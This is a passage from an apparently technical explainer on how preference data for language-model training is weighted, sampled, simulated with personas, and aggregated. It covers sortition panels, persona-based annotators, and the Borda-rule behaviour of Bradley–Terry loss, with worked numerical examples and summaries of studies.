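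Evidence from opinion polling is less encouraging than the simulation. Pew Research Center's *Weighting Online Opt In Samples* (2018) examines polls of people who sign up for online surveys, much as crowdworkers sign up for paid tasks. It cites two earlier studies in which demographic weighting often reduced bias only slightly and sometimes increased it. In Pew's own earlier comparison of nine such samples, the most accurate one used a more elaborate procedure that also weighted on internet use, voter registration, party and ideology.

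Weighting can increase bias when a group's annotators are not typical of the group. Suppose 20% of the population is over 65, and 80% of them prefer response y, compared with 50% of everyone else. True support for y is 56%. Now suppose only 5% of annotators are over 65, and because they are comfortable doing paid tasks online, only 30% of them prefer y. The unweighted estimate is 49%. Weighting the older annotators up to 20% lowers the estimate to 46%, further from the true 56%.

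### What does weighting cost?

Unequal weights make an estimate depend more heavily on fewer people. Survey researchers measure the loss with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

When groups A and B count equally, each member of A has a weight of 0.625 and each member of B has a weight of 2.5. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 156.25, so the effective sample size is 100² / 156.25, or 64. The 100 annotators provide about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. By the same formula, WebGPT's 56 contractors were equivalent to about 18. This rule of thumb assumes that opinions vary about as much in one group as in another.

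The benefit of weighting depends on how much the groups disagree. The change in support equals the change in a group's share multiplied by the difference between the groups. Raising group B from 20% to 50% of the weight changes support by 0.3 × 48 = 14.4 points, which is the difference between the last two rows of the first table. If the groups had differed by only 4 points, the same weights would have changed support by 1.2 points, while increasing the typical sampling error from about 5 points to about 6.2. The weighted estimate would then be less accurate on average than the unweighted one.

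### Prompts have weights too

A prompt's influence also depends on how many terms it adds to the loss. Sana and colleagues turned PRISM's ratings into comparisons by pairing all the responses that an annotator had scored differently at the same point in a conversation. A message with four differently scored responses produces six comparisons, so it can count six times as much as a message with two, which produces only one. They also set no minimum difference in score, and a gap of one point counted as much as a gap of 90.

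When annotators write their own prompts, weighting people also weights the topics they raise. For example, PRISM's older annotators raised elections and travel more often, so giving them more weight would also make those topics more prominent. Researchers can avoid this by supplying the prompts, as Ali and colleagues did, but then the researchers choose the topics.

The mix of topics in training prompts may differ from the mix in real conversations. Developers can correct for this as in post-stratification, by weighting each prompt by its topic's share of real conversations divided by that topic's share of training prompts. If personal troubles account for 10% of conversations but 2% of training prompts, each of those prompts gets a weight of 5.

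How much the mix of prompts matters depends on whether the model can learn different behaviour for different prompts. Suppose 90% of training prompts are about coding and 10% are about grief, and people prefer the terser response in 70% of the coding comparisons but only 20% of the grief comparisons. A model that separates the two subjects can satisfy both majorities. A model that learns a single habit will be terse even when the prompt is about grief, because 65% of all comparisons favour the terser response. If the two subjects had equal weight, that figure would be 45%.

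These weights can reasonably depend on more than usage figures. Questions about suicide may be rare, but a bad answer to one can do far more harm than a bad recipe. How much each subject should count is partly a judgment about what matters, and matching the training data to real traffic leaves that judgment to the people who use the system most.

### Can a sample of people and prompts represent the whole?

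*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies how well decisions based on a sample of people and issues reflect the views of the whole population. For a language model, an issue might be a choice between two responses to a prompt. Each issue has a saliency, which represents its importance and sets its chance of being sampled. Each item in the sample pairs one issue with one person's preference about it.

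Qiu judges a collective decision C by how many people agree with it:

U(C) = average over issues i of the share of people who prefer C's choice on i

The average weights each issue by its saliency. For issues with two options, Qiu proves that agreement in the sample is a reliable guide to agreement in the population if the sample size is at least

(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

where c is a constant. With a sample this large, the two levels of agreement differ by at most ε for every decision the model could produce, with probability at least 1 − δ. V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of the model's flexibility. It is the largest number of issues on which the model could produce every possible combination of answers.

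The formula does not include population size, so a sample can in principle represent a billion people as well as it can represent a million. Halving the permitted error requires roughly four times as much data. A more flexible model also needs more data, because it can fit accidental features of the sample.

The theorem also supports majority voting on such issues. If a developer picks the decision with the most agreement in the sample, agreement with that decision in the population will be within 2ε of the best available. The bound is 2ε because the sample may overstate agreement with the chosen decision and understate agreement with the best one, each by up to ε.

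These results assume that issues are sampled in proportion to their salience, and people's preferences in proportion to their frequency in the population. Preference datasets rarely meet either condition. If the annotators or prompts are skewed, collecting more data the same way only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong population's views. The theorem also assumes that each item is an independent draw, but 500 comparisons from one annotator contain less information about the public than one comparison from each of 500 people. Because V can be enormous for a large neural network, the formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for calculating how much data to collect.

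Even with a perfectly representative sample, maximizing average agreement would not protect minorities. A group that makes up 40% of the population and disagrees with the rest on every issue could lose every decision, and average agreement would still be as high as possible.

Qiu proves counterparts of Arrow's theorem for issues with three or more options. The basic version assumes that the collective decision can combine any rankings. No method based on samples can then always respect unanimous preferences, rank two options without regard to a third, and settle on a definite order whenever the population is not evenly split between two options. This holds even if the method is allowed a small chance of failure that shrinks as the sample grows. A stronger version covers models that can produce only some combinations of rankings. The conflict remains, however large the sample, if the model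 can reorder three or more options on at least one issue without changing any of its other rankings.

### Choosing annotators by lottery

Citizens' assemblies often choose their members by sortition, a lottery designed to make them resemble the public. Sana and colleagues applied sortition to the 1,394 PRISM annotators whose ratings yielded usable comparisons. Their target population was adults in the United States.

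The panel had quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, based on census estimates and, for religion, a Pew survey. Each category's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its share of the population. For example, a group that makes up half of all adults had to fill between 66 and 79 of the 145 places. The panel had 145 people because that was the largest size that could satisfy all the quotas. Each quota covered only one trait, so the quotas guaranteed a minimum number of women and of older people, but not of older women. People who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say" had no quota.

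Many panels can meet such quotas. The researchers used an existing algorithm that assigns each acceptable panel a probability. It sets these probabilities to make the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Each annotator's resulting chance of being on the panel is their inclusion probability πᵢ. Annotators from groups that are scarce in the pool have a higher chance because fewer people can fill those groups' quotas.

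The researchers used the lottery in two ways. For the "hard panel", they drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons. For the "soft panel", they kept everyone's comparisons and set each annotator's weight to πᵢ. In both cases, they divided each person's contribution by the number of comparisons that person supplied.

On average, the two methods have the same loss. Let Lᵢ be annotator i's average loss and k the size of the panel. The loss for a single hard panel is the sum of its members' Lᵢ, divided by k. Since annotator i appears on the panel with probability πᵢ, the average over all possible panels is

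(1/k) × Σᵢ πᵢ Lᵢ

The inclusion probabilities add up to k, so this is exactly the soft panel's loss. Suppose a panel needs one older and one younger person, and the pool contains one older person, Ann, and two younger people, Ben and Cal. Ann is always on the panel, while Ben and Cal each have a 50% chance. On average across the two possible panels, Ann has half the influence and Ben and Cal have a quarter each. Weighting Ann by 1 and Ben and Cal by 0.5 each, their chances of being on the panel, gives the same result.

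The researchers trained Llama models of three sizes with DPO, starting from versions that Meta had trained only to predict text. They tested the models on 75 principles for AI behaviour from a public exercise with about 1,000 American adults. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The table shows the results for the largest models, which had 8 billion parameters. A model earned 4 points for each first place and none for last place.

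| Training data | Annotators | Comparisons | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | none | none | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the hard panel's model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time and the model trained on PRISM's US sample 57.6% of the time. The soft panel's model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The order was the same at all three model sizes. The soft panel's lead over unweighted training grew from 0.04 points for the smallest model to 0.08 for the largest.

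### Did representativeness produce the improvement?

Most of the hard panel's lead over unweighted training is difficult to attribute to representation. The hard and soft panels give the same groups the same influence on average, but the hard panel's lead over the soft panel was about six times the soft panel's lead over unweighted training.

The amount of data may explain the ranking, which among the trained models runs from the smallest dataset to the largest. Sana and colleagues gave every model the same number of training steps, so training made about 2 passes through the full dataset but about 20 through the hard panel's. Since the models had not yet learned to hold a conversation, repeated training on a small set of examples may have improved their answers in ways unrelated to anyone's values. The researchers checked part of this by shortening the training on the two small datasets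 until those models had changed about as much as the others. The order stayed the same and the gaps narrowed slightly, but the hard panel's model was still trained on each comparison about 12 times.

The study's five conditions do not include the obvious control, a panel of 145 annotators chosen at random, with the same training and normalisation. If that panel's model did as well as the hard panel's, the quotas would not be responsible for the improvement.

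The result could also be due to chance, because the researchers drew only one hard panel. Their confidence intervals measure variation between rankings or questions, not how much the result would change with a different panel. Kirk and colleagues had found that rankings of models by 100 randomly chosen PRISM annotators were largely noise, and the hard panel, with 145 people, was not much larger.

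The panel was also less American than its target suggests. Only 56 of its 145 members were in PRISM's US study, and 27 were in the UK study. The quotas made the panel resemble American adults in age, religion and the other listed traits, but not in country of residence. PRISM's own US sample did consist of Americans, but it produced a lower-scoring model, which is surprising if the test measures agreement with American values.

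Comparing the soft panel with unweighted training is a better test, because both used the same preference data. But the soft panel made two changes at once, adjusting for demographics and stopping people with more comparisons from having more influence. A model trained with equal weight for each annotator would separate the two effects. PRISM's annotators mostly judged different conversations, so a flexible model could fit many of their choices without trading one person's preferences against another's. This may be one reason the weights had such a small effect.

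GPT-5.2 produced the scores. Its five rankings of the same answers agreed well with one another, which shows that it was consistent, but not that the public would agree with it. No human judges took part in the evaluation, so the study does not show whether members of underrepresented groups preferred the resulting models.

*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a later version listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, reports further tests with different panel sizes and weighting functions and a second dataset. Its abstract describes the benefit as "dataset-dependent". The hard panel still did best on PRISM, but the soft panel was more competitive where choosing a panel meant discarding much higher-quality data. The abstract does not mention a random panel.

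The two studies give some evidence that weighting can help slightly, and much weaker evidence that a representative panel is better than any other panel of the same size. For a developer who already has a large dataset, the soft panel is also statistically safer. It does not depend on a single random draw, and its effective sample size is at least the hard panel's 145 because no inclusion probability can exceed 1.

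### Can weights restore a missing group?

Weighting, like any other method of counting, cannot recover the preferences of a group with no annotators. The post-stratification formula would divide by zero. A developer could ignore the group or merge it with a similar one, but either choice assumes its members would have agreed with other people.

Without that assumption, the data can only give a range for a response's true support. In the earlier example, where the 10% who preferred the religious response z were missing, true support for the mixed response y could have been anywhere from 90% to 100%, and more data from the other 90% would not have narrowed that range.

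A group with few members presents a similar problem. PRISM includes 5 Hindus among 1,500 annotators. Weighting them up to 15% of the total weight, roughly the share of Hindus in the world's population, would give each of them about 50 times the influence of any other annotator. The effective sample size would fall from 1,500 to about 200. Any unusual views held by those five people, all of them fluent in English and registered with Prolific, would then stand for the views of over a billion people.

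The alternatives are to recruit members of the group or to predict their preferences from personas, which are written profiles of real or invented people. Recruitment can burden the groups involved. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) proposes collecting more human judgments from groups whose views language models predict poorly, but notes that these groups are often already marginalised and would have to do more of the work.

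### Are demographics a good guide to values?

Developers usually weight by age, gender or education because censuses record these traits. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* calls them "coarse proxies for perspective". If people's values vary widely within each demographic group, a pool can match the census on every trait and still have an unrepresentative mix of values.

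Ali and colleagues found low agreement within groups, which suggests that this is a real risk. On toxicity, agreement ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black annotators, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured how much different kinds of information about a person help to predict that person's ratings. They trained a language model to predict the ratings given no information about the person, the person's demographics, examples of the person's earlier ratings, or a "value profile", a short description of the person's values that another model had inferred from those earlier ratings. They tested the predictions on people who were not in the training data.

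Earlier ratings helped most. Value profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in those ratings on the four largest datasets. Demographics generally gave only a small and statistically insignificant improvement. The exception was OpinionQA, where political affiliation strongly predicted people's answers to opinion polls. The results on PRISM were too noisy to support firm conclusions.

The comparison somewhat favours value profiles, because they come from the same person's ratings on the same kind of task, but other studies had similar results. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that language models trained on five datasets could not reproduce individual annotators' judgments from demographic traits alone, but predicted them much better with examples of how those people had rated other texts. The annotators were all American. *ExpertIVS* (2026) simulates people's answers to questions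 about values in 12 countries. Removing demographics from its detailed descriptions of people's values lowered accuracy only from 90.78% to 90.54%. Demographics were also hard to infer from those descriptions, with average accuracy ranging from 39.5% in Kenya to 59.2% in the UK.

These studies mostly concern predictions about individuals, but a trait that barely helps predict one person's choice can still affect an average. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another prefer the first of two responses. Knowing someone's group hardly helps predict that person's choice, but raising the second group's share of the weight from 10% to 50% raises overall support for the first response from 46% to 50%. If β is 0.1 and the two responses start out equally likely, the trained model would then give the first response 50% of the time instead of 17%.

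Demographic weighting is worth considering when groups differ on the subject and each group has enough annotators. Developers can check both conditions before training. On political subjects, party or ideology may be a better basis for weighting than age or gender, as Pew's most accurate sample and the OpinionQA results suggest.

Weighting by values might work better still. Sorensen and colleagues sorted annotators into groups with similar value profiles, and these groups predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of comparable size. On OpinionQA and a dataset of toxicity ratings, just two such groups captured more than half of the useful information about individuals. But no census records how many people hold each set of values, so a developer would first have to survey the target population.

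## Can simulated personas stand in for missing people?

A developer who cannot recruit members of a group can give a language model a persona, which is a written profile of a member, and ask it to judge responses as that person would. These judgments cost very little, and personas can describe people who would never sign up for paid tasks online. But the judgments are useful only if they are accurate for the missing group, which is hard to check when the developer has judgments from few or none of its actual members.

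### How a persona is built

The simplest persona is a list of demographic traits. For example, *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) prompts a model to role-play a user of a given gender, race, age and education, then to rate an AI assistant's reply to a query and justify the rating. Rating two replies to the same query produces a comparison. Researchers can also record the probability the model assigns to each option, so that a label can show, for example, a 70% preference and not just a choice.

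Richer personas add a person's survey answers, earlier ratings or description of their values. Where such information is missing, a model can invent it. Suppose a census record describes a 68-year-old widow with a high-school education. The record doesn't show whether she would welcome a mention of faith after a death, but her answer to a survey question about religion would be evidence. If a model writes her biography instead, her faith or lack of it comes from the model's own associations.

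Invented details can distort a whole simulated population. When asked to write personas from personality test results alone, GPT-4o made 29% of them non-binary, according to *The Personality Trap* (2026). *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) simulated US presidential elections and found that the results moved further left as models wrote more of the personas' details, until every state voted Democratic. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026), 98.2% of one set of California personas voted Democratic and none voted Republican. The real shares in 2024 were 58.7% and 38.5%.

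Many studies don't specify whom their simulated personas represent. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 persona studies and found that 43% aimed at an undifferentiated general population and only 35% explicitly discussed representativeness.

### From census records to preferences

*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) is an early testbed for pluralistic alignment. Its personas start from individual US Census Bureau records, which preserve real combinations of traits such as age, income and education. GPT-4 rejected about 8.5% of the resulting profiles as inconsistent. The researchers then added personality scores, along with values and mannerisms from hand-written lists, and used GPT-4 to fill in details such as lifestyle. This produced 1,586 personas.

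The researchers kept 3,868 questions from PRISM that GPT-4 classified as controversial. They assigned the questions to personas at random so that a persona's traits would not predict its topics. GPT-4 answered each question without information about the persona, then rewrote the answer to suit it. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the persona's preferred one. It contains 317,200 comparisons, 200 for each persona.

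The labels are therefore an assumption of the procedure. When GPT-4 role-played the personas and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time, but it had also written both. Castricato and colleagues also ran a human check in which 80 people imitated 20 of the personas. GPT-4's agreement with them was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. This shows that people and GPT-4 make similar guesses about what such a person would want, but both could be wrong in the same way, as when a 25-year-old participant and GPT-4 both misjudge a 70-year-old widow.

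### From a values survey to preferences

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, started from what real people had told interviewers. Their source, the Integrated Values Survey, covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. It uses nationally representative samples and face-to-face interviews, so it reaches many people whom crowdwork platforms do not. The researchers turned its answers into preferences in four steps:

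1. They sorted the questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about how people ought to live or act. They dropped questions about the state of the world, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal habits, such as attending religious services.
2. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.
3. For each respondent and question group, a language model received the person's demographic profile and answers. It wrote five realistic prompts, each with one response that fitted the answers and one that took a contrasting position.
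4. A second prompt expanded these short responses into normal assistant replies without changing their positions.

The current release contains about 500,000 comparisons. The respondents never saw any of the responses, so each label depends on a model inferring from a general value what a person would prefer in a particular case. Someone who told an interviewer that family matters more than leisure might still think a friend should go on holiday instead of helping a cousin move house.

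The synthetic data kept much of the survey's variety. In a test with five countries, a simple classifier identified a respondent's country 89.4% of the time from the survey answers and 78.0% of the time from the synthetic preferences. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Differences between respondents from the same country also remained about as large as in the survey.

Agarwal and colleagues then trained a separate version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for each of the five countries. They tested the models on 900 everyday dilemmas covering nine cultural dimensions, such as attitudes to hierarchy and to planning ahead. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared each model's averages with the country's scores in an earlier study of middle managers. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model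 which country the user came from reduced it by at most 6.3%. In a separate test for India with equal amounts of training data, preferences based on the survey reduced the error by 18.1% and preferences based on invented personas reduced it by 7.0%, so the real answers evidently contained information that the personas lacked.

The researchers also recruited 176 human evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan, who saw pairs of responses and chose the one "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. They preferred the adapted model to the original 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result was not significantly above chance. In a second comparison, evaluators preferred the PLURAL model to one trained on Community Alignment, a dataset of real people's preferences, 62% of the time in India but only 52% in Brazil.

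Evaluators judged which response was typical of a country rather than which they would want themselves, so a response that matches a national stereotype could win this test even if most people in the country disliked it. The evaluators were also disproportionately young and male. Although the survey covered Malaysia and Zimbabwe, the researchers could not test the resulting models there because Prolific had too few workers in those countries.

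After training, the models for different countries also kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles. Training them to imitate the preferred responses, without using the rejected ones, raised this to 30%. Since the test compared each model with a national average, it does not show whether minorities within a country kept any influence.

### Do simulated people answer like real ones?

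Several studies have given models the profiles of real people and compared the models' answers with what those people said. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested two Claude and two Llama models on a survey of Americans and a survey covering 63 countries. As a baseline, they used a table that returned the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American survey, the best model matched the table's accuracy of 59%. On the international survey, the table was right 39% of the time and the best model 28%.

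The models were better at estimating the distribution of answers across a whole population, especially when asked for probabilities. A developer who checks only that distribution could therefore miss serious errors about particular groups.

Chen and colleagues measured stereotyping by how much of the variation in answers group membership explains. Among real Americans, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. In the models' simulated answers, they explained up to 67%, so the models also flattened the differences between people with the same political views. Larger models were not consistently better.

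When personas contain only demographics, flattening occurs because the model cannot tell apart people with identical profiles. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the example of two 67-year-old white women, one of whom eats 800 calories a day and the other 2,200.

More information about each person can help, as *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) concludes from earlier studies, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) examined "digital twins", personas that combine demographics with extensive data about one real person. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. According to a summary in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. A study of trust in health care, *Assessing the Human-Likeness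 of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), also found simulated answers more tightly clustered than real ones, with fewer at the extremes.

### Which groups do the models get wrong?

The most direct evidence about missing annotators comes from Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They compared 23 models with 971 real annotators who had rated how offensive, polite or intimate texts were. For each text, they scored how closely a model matched a group's ratings, using the same 0-to-1 measure as Santurkar and colleagues. They tested the models first with no profile in the prompt and then with a profile of the group.

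Without a profile, the models generally matched White and college-educated annotators best. Adding a profile made the instruction-tuned models, which are trained to act as assistants, slightly more accurate for White annotators and for men, but less accurate for women and for Asian and Black annotators. The effect was largest for offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.087 for Black women.

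The table shows how far some groups' actual average ratings differed from the overall average, and how far the profile moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rating | Group | Real difference | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black annotators | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness | White annotators | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness | Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
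| Politeness | Black annotators | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness | Asian annotators | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models exaggerated the real difference in Black annotators' offensiveness ratings, created a difference for women where there was almost none, and moved in the wrong direction for Asian annotators' politeness ratings.

By contrast, a profile improved the accuracy of models trained only to predict text for every gender, racial and educational group. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore suggest that instruction tuning may cause the problem. That stage often includes preference training, so gaps in earlier preference datasets may be one reason the resulting models simulate some groups badly, though the study doesn't test this. The study covers only English texts with about six ratings each, and its largest model had 70 billion parameters.

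### Simulating PRISM's annotators

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of PRISM's annotators two years later to talk to four models and rank them. They then had GPT-4o play each annotator, using the person's demographics, stated values and own description of how an AI should behave. This let them compare each persona with the person it described.

The simulated rankings were close to the human ones in aggregate but much less accurate for individuals. When GPT-4o read an annotator's actual conversations, it identified their favourite model 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When it held its own conversations, it was right 32.3% of the time. Annotators' own ratings and rankings gave the same favourite 68.8% of the time, so human inconsistency explains only part of the gap.

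Some of the simulated choices depended on the order of the options. In the simulation where GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as best 44.9% of the time and the model listed last 7.2%. The human annotators only slightly favored the model listed last. A developer who forgot to shuffle the options would record GPT-4o's position bias as a preference for the model listed first.

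The simulated annotators also favoured general policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work, while topics such as abortion, Israel–Palestine and UK immigration came almost entirely from real people. Simulated conversations were more alike than human ones in every type of conversation, most of all when the subject was emotional wellbeing. Using personas to write prompts could therefore leave out the divisive and personal subjects that a preference dataset most needs. Kirk and colleagues note that newer simulation methods are more advanced than the simple role-play they tested.

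### Where should a few human labels go?

A developer may be able to afford human labels for only some comparisons and use a model's predictions for the rest. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose a method for choosing which comparisons humans should label. Each persona in their setup has M comparisons, and a model predicts the probability that the persona prefers the first response in each one.

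Each persona has a "supervision utility", which measures how accurately the training labels represent that person:

Uᵢ = 1 − (1/M) × Σⱼ eᵢⱼ

Here eᵢⱼ is the expected squared error of the label for persona i's j-th comparison. If the model predicts a 90% chance that the person prefers a response, the squared error is 0.01 if they do and 0.81 if they prefer the other one. A human label reduces the error to zero.

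The method then combines the utilities into a welfare function:

J = Σᵢ wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ

The priority weight wᵢ lets a developer count some people more than others. The inequality parameter ρ is at most 1, and ε is a small positive number that prevents numerical problems. When ρ is 0, a logarithm replaces the power. When ρ is 1, an equal reduction in error counts the same for everyone with the same weight. Lower values favour the people whose preferences the labels represent worst, and very negative values approach a max-min rule, which puts the worst-off person first.

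The value of a human label is approximately

(eᵢⱼ / M) × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^(ρ − 1)

Suppose ρ is −5, ε is 0.5, and two personas have equal weights and utilities of 0.7 and 0.9. The last factor is 1.2⁻⁶ for the first and 1.4⁻⁶ for the second, so an equal reduction in error counts (1.4/1.2)⁶, or about 2.5, times as much for the first persona. If the developer doubles the second persona's weight, the ratio falls to about 1.3. With that doubled weight, the second persona takes priority once human labels have raised the first persona's utility to 0.8.

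The true errors are unknown before anyone collects the human labels. Ding and colleagues estimate them by averaging the predictions of three larger models, which stand in for the person's real preferences. A greedy algorithm then selects the comparison that would increase estimated welfare most, updates that persona's utility, and repeats until the budget runs out. The researchers prove that this finds the best selection for the estimated errors, but the estimates themselves may be wrong.

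They tested the method on Roleplay, a collection of synthetic personas, using four regional sets for training. The small model predicted 80% of the labels, and the other 20% came from the dataset. They measured how well the trained models predicted preferences in new comparisons. With ρ at −5 and double weight for a randomly chosen tenth of the personas, the method recovered 75% to 86% of the gap between training only on predicted labels and only on the dataset's labels. With the same priorities, choosing the comparisons the small model was least certain about recovered 40% to 49%.

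The "human" labels in these training experiments also came from a language model, which produced the preferences of Roleplay's synthetic personas. The result shows that a limited number of labels can bring a small model closer to another model's simulation of these preferences, but it does not show that the small model gets closer to real people's preferences. The study used real answers from OpinionQA only to test the selection of labels. In a small additional test, 13 people ranked responses by how well they suited the personas, but they were not the people described.

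Changing the priorities also had little effect on the trained models. Across four combinations of priority and inequality settings in two regions, each measure changed by at most 0.13 percentage points for personas seen in training. One reason may be that the personas started out quite similar. In the African set, average utility was about 0.82, and the lowest tenth averaged about 0.77. At those values, an inequality parameter of −5 gives the same reduction in error only about 1.3 times as much weight when it goes to the worse-off group. Real populations with larger differences in accuracy could give different results.

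### What if the simulator is wrong about the missing group?

Suppose a missing group makes up 10% of the population, and 75% of its members prefer a condolence message that mentions faith. Among everyone else, 48% prefer it, so true support across the population is 50.7%. The developer then adds personas for the missing group, but the model predicts that only 45% of the group's members prefer the message.

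| Data | Support for the message | How often the trained model sends it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's real preferences | 50.7% | 57% |
| Missing group left out | 48.0% | 31% |
| Missing group simulated | 47.7% | 28% |

The last column again assumes that β is 0.1 and that both messages are equally likely at the start. Using personas here gives a slightly worse result than leaving the group out, although the dataset now appears to include everyone.

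Simulating a group is better than leaving it out only if the simulation's error about the group is smaller than the group's real difference from other people. Here the error is 30 points and the real difference is 27, so the simulation doesn't help. By this test, the profile changes measured by Occhipinti and colleagues would help with Black annotators' ratings of offensiveness, if the developer added them to an accurate overall average. For women's ratings of offensiveness and Asian annotators' ratings of politeness, ignoring the group would be more accurate.

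Generating more personas does not fix such an error, and giving the group more weight increases the error's effect on overall support. A 30-point error changes overall support by 3 points if the group has 10% of the weight, and by 15 points if it has 50%.

Ding and colleagues' method can miss these errors if its larger models make them too. Suppose a persona represents someone who has a 90% chance of preferring the religious message, but the small model and the larger models all predict a 10% chance. The estimated squared error is then 0.09, while the true expected error is 0.73. A comparison on which the small model is evenly split has an estimated error of 0.25, so it would get a human label first. The method would also treat the badly represented person as well served and give them lower priority.

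A developer can estimate the simulator's error by surveying a random sample of real people from the group. Suppose 74% of 50 sampled members prefer the message that mentions faith, while the simulator's average prediction for the same 50 people is 46%. The developer can add the 28-point difference to the simulator's 45% estimate for the whole group, giving 73%. Ding and colleagues tested a related correction, which improved results for the worst-represented personas but made little difference to the average.

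Such a correction is only as reliable as the human sample behind it. With 50 people, the typical sampling error is about 6 points. The simulator can reduce that error only to the extent that it predicts how individuals differ, which the models in these studies did poorly. If the developer can't reach anyone in the group, they have no data to correct the simulator with, and several models may agree only because they share a stereotype.

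## Which voting rule does standard training apply?

After a developer decides who supplies comparisons and how much each one counts, the loss function determines how the comparisons combine into a ranking of responses. Under idealised conditions, the Bradley–Terry loss produces the same ranking as the Borda rule.

### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

Take one prompt with a fixed set of responses, and let P(a over b) be the share of annotators who prefer a to b. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the loss is proportional to

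L = −Σ P(a over b) × log σ(r(a) − r(b))

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts a gap in scores into a predicted share of annotators. When the loss is at its minimum, its derivative with respect to each score is zero. For every response a, this gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a over b)

where both sums run over the other responses b. The right-hand side is a's Borda score, its total support across all its contests. The left-hand side is the total support that the model predicts. Training therefore gets each response's total right, but not necessarily its result in any single contest.

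We still need to show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(b)) over all responses b, including a itself. At t = r(a), the term for a itself is ½, so f(r(a)) equals a's Borda score plus ½. The function f is the same for every response and always rises with t, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who studied it long before language models existed. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved the result for preference training with annotators who disagree.

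The proof assumes that every pair is compared equally often and that data is unlimited, so the shares are known exactly. It also assumes that the model can give each response any score, whatever it gives similar responses, and that some finite set of scores fits the data best. No such set exists if everyone prefers one response to all the others, because raising that response's score always improves the fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore also cover a version of the loss with a small penalty on large scores.

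### A winner that most people rank second

In the example of the grieving user, 60% of annotators prefer the secular response x to both alternatives. Its Borda score is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The mixed response y, which offers practical help and mentions faith, scores 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, and the religious response z scores 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Standard training therefore ranks y first, ahead of the Condorcet winner x.

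The fitted model gets the contest between x and y backwards:

| Contest | Annotators' actual split | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| x against y | 60 to 40 | 46 to 54 |
| x against z | 60 to 40 | 74 to 26 |
| y against z | 90 to 10 | 76 to 24 |

No set of scores can match all three splits. Since x does equally well against y and z, matching its results would require y and z to have equal scores, but annotators prefer y to z by 90 to 10. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that the conflict with majority rule depends on such a misfit, because if the population's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the highest-scoring response is also the Condorcet winner.

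There is a reasonable case for choosing y. It is nobody's last choice, and its average position is slightly better than x's (1.7 against 1.8). Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over deep support, which makes it less likely to pick a response that a large minority strongly dislikes. That is a sensible priority for a chatbot that has to send everyone the same message.

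The same tendency can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. A response that most people rank first can even lose, as x does here. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) calls a similar outcome counterintuitive. In its example, three of five people like blue best, but red wins because the other two put blue last.

A more awkward objection is that y wins only because z is included. If the developer removes z, x beats y by 0.6 to 0.4, although no annotator has changed their mind about x or y. Borda therefore violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives condition. Adding near-copies of z would help y even more.

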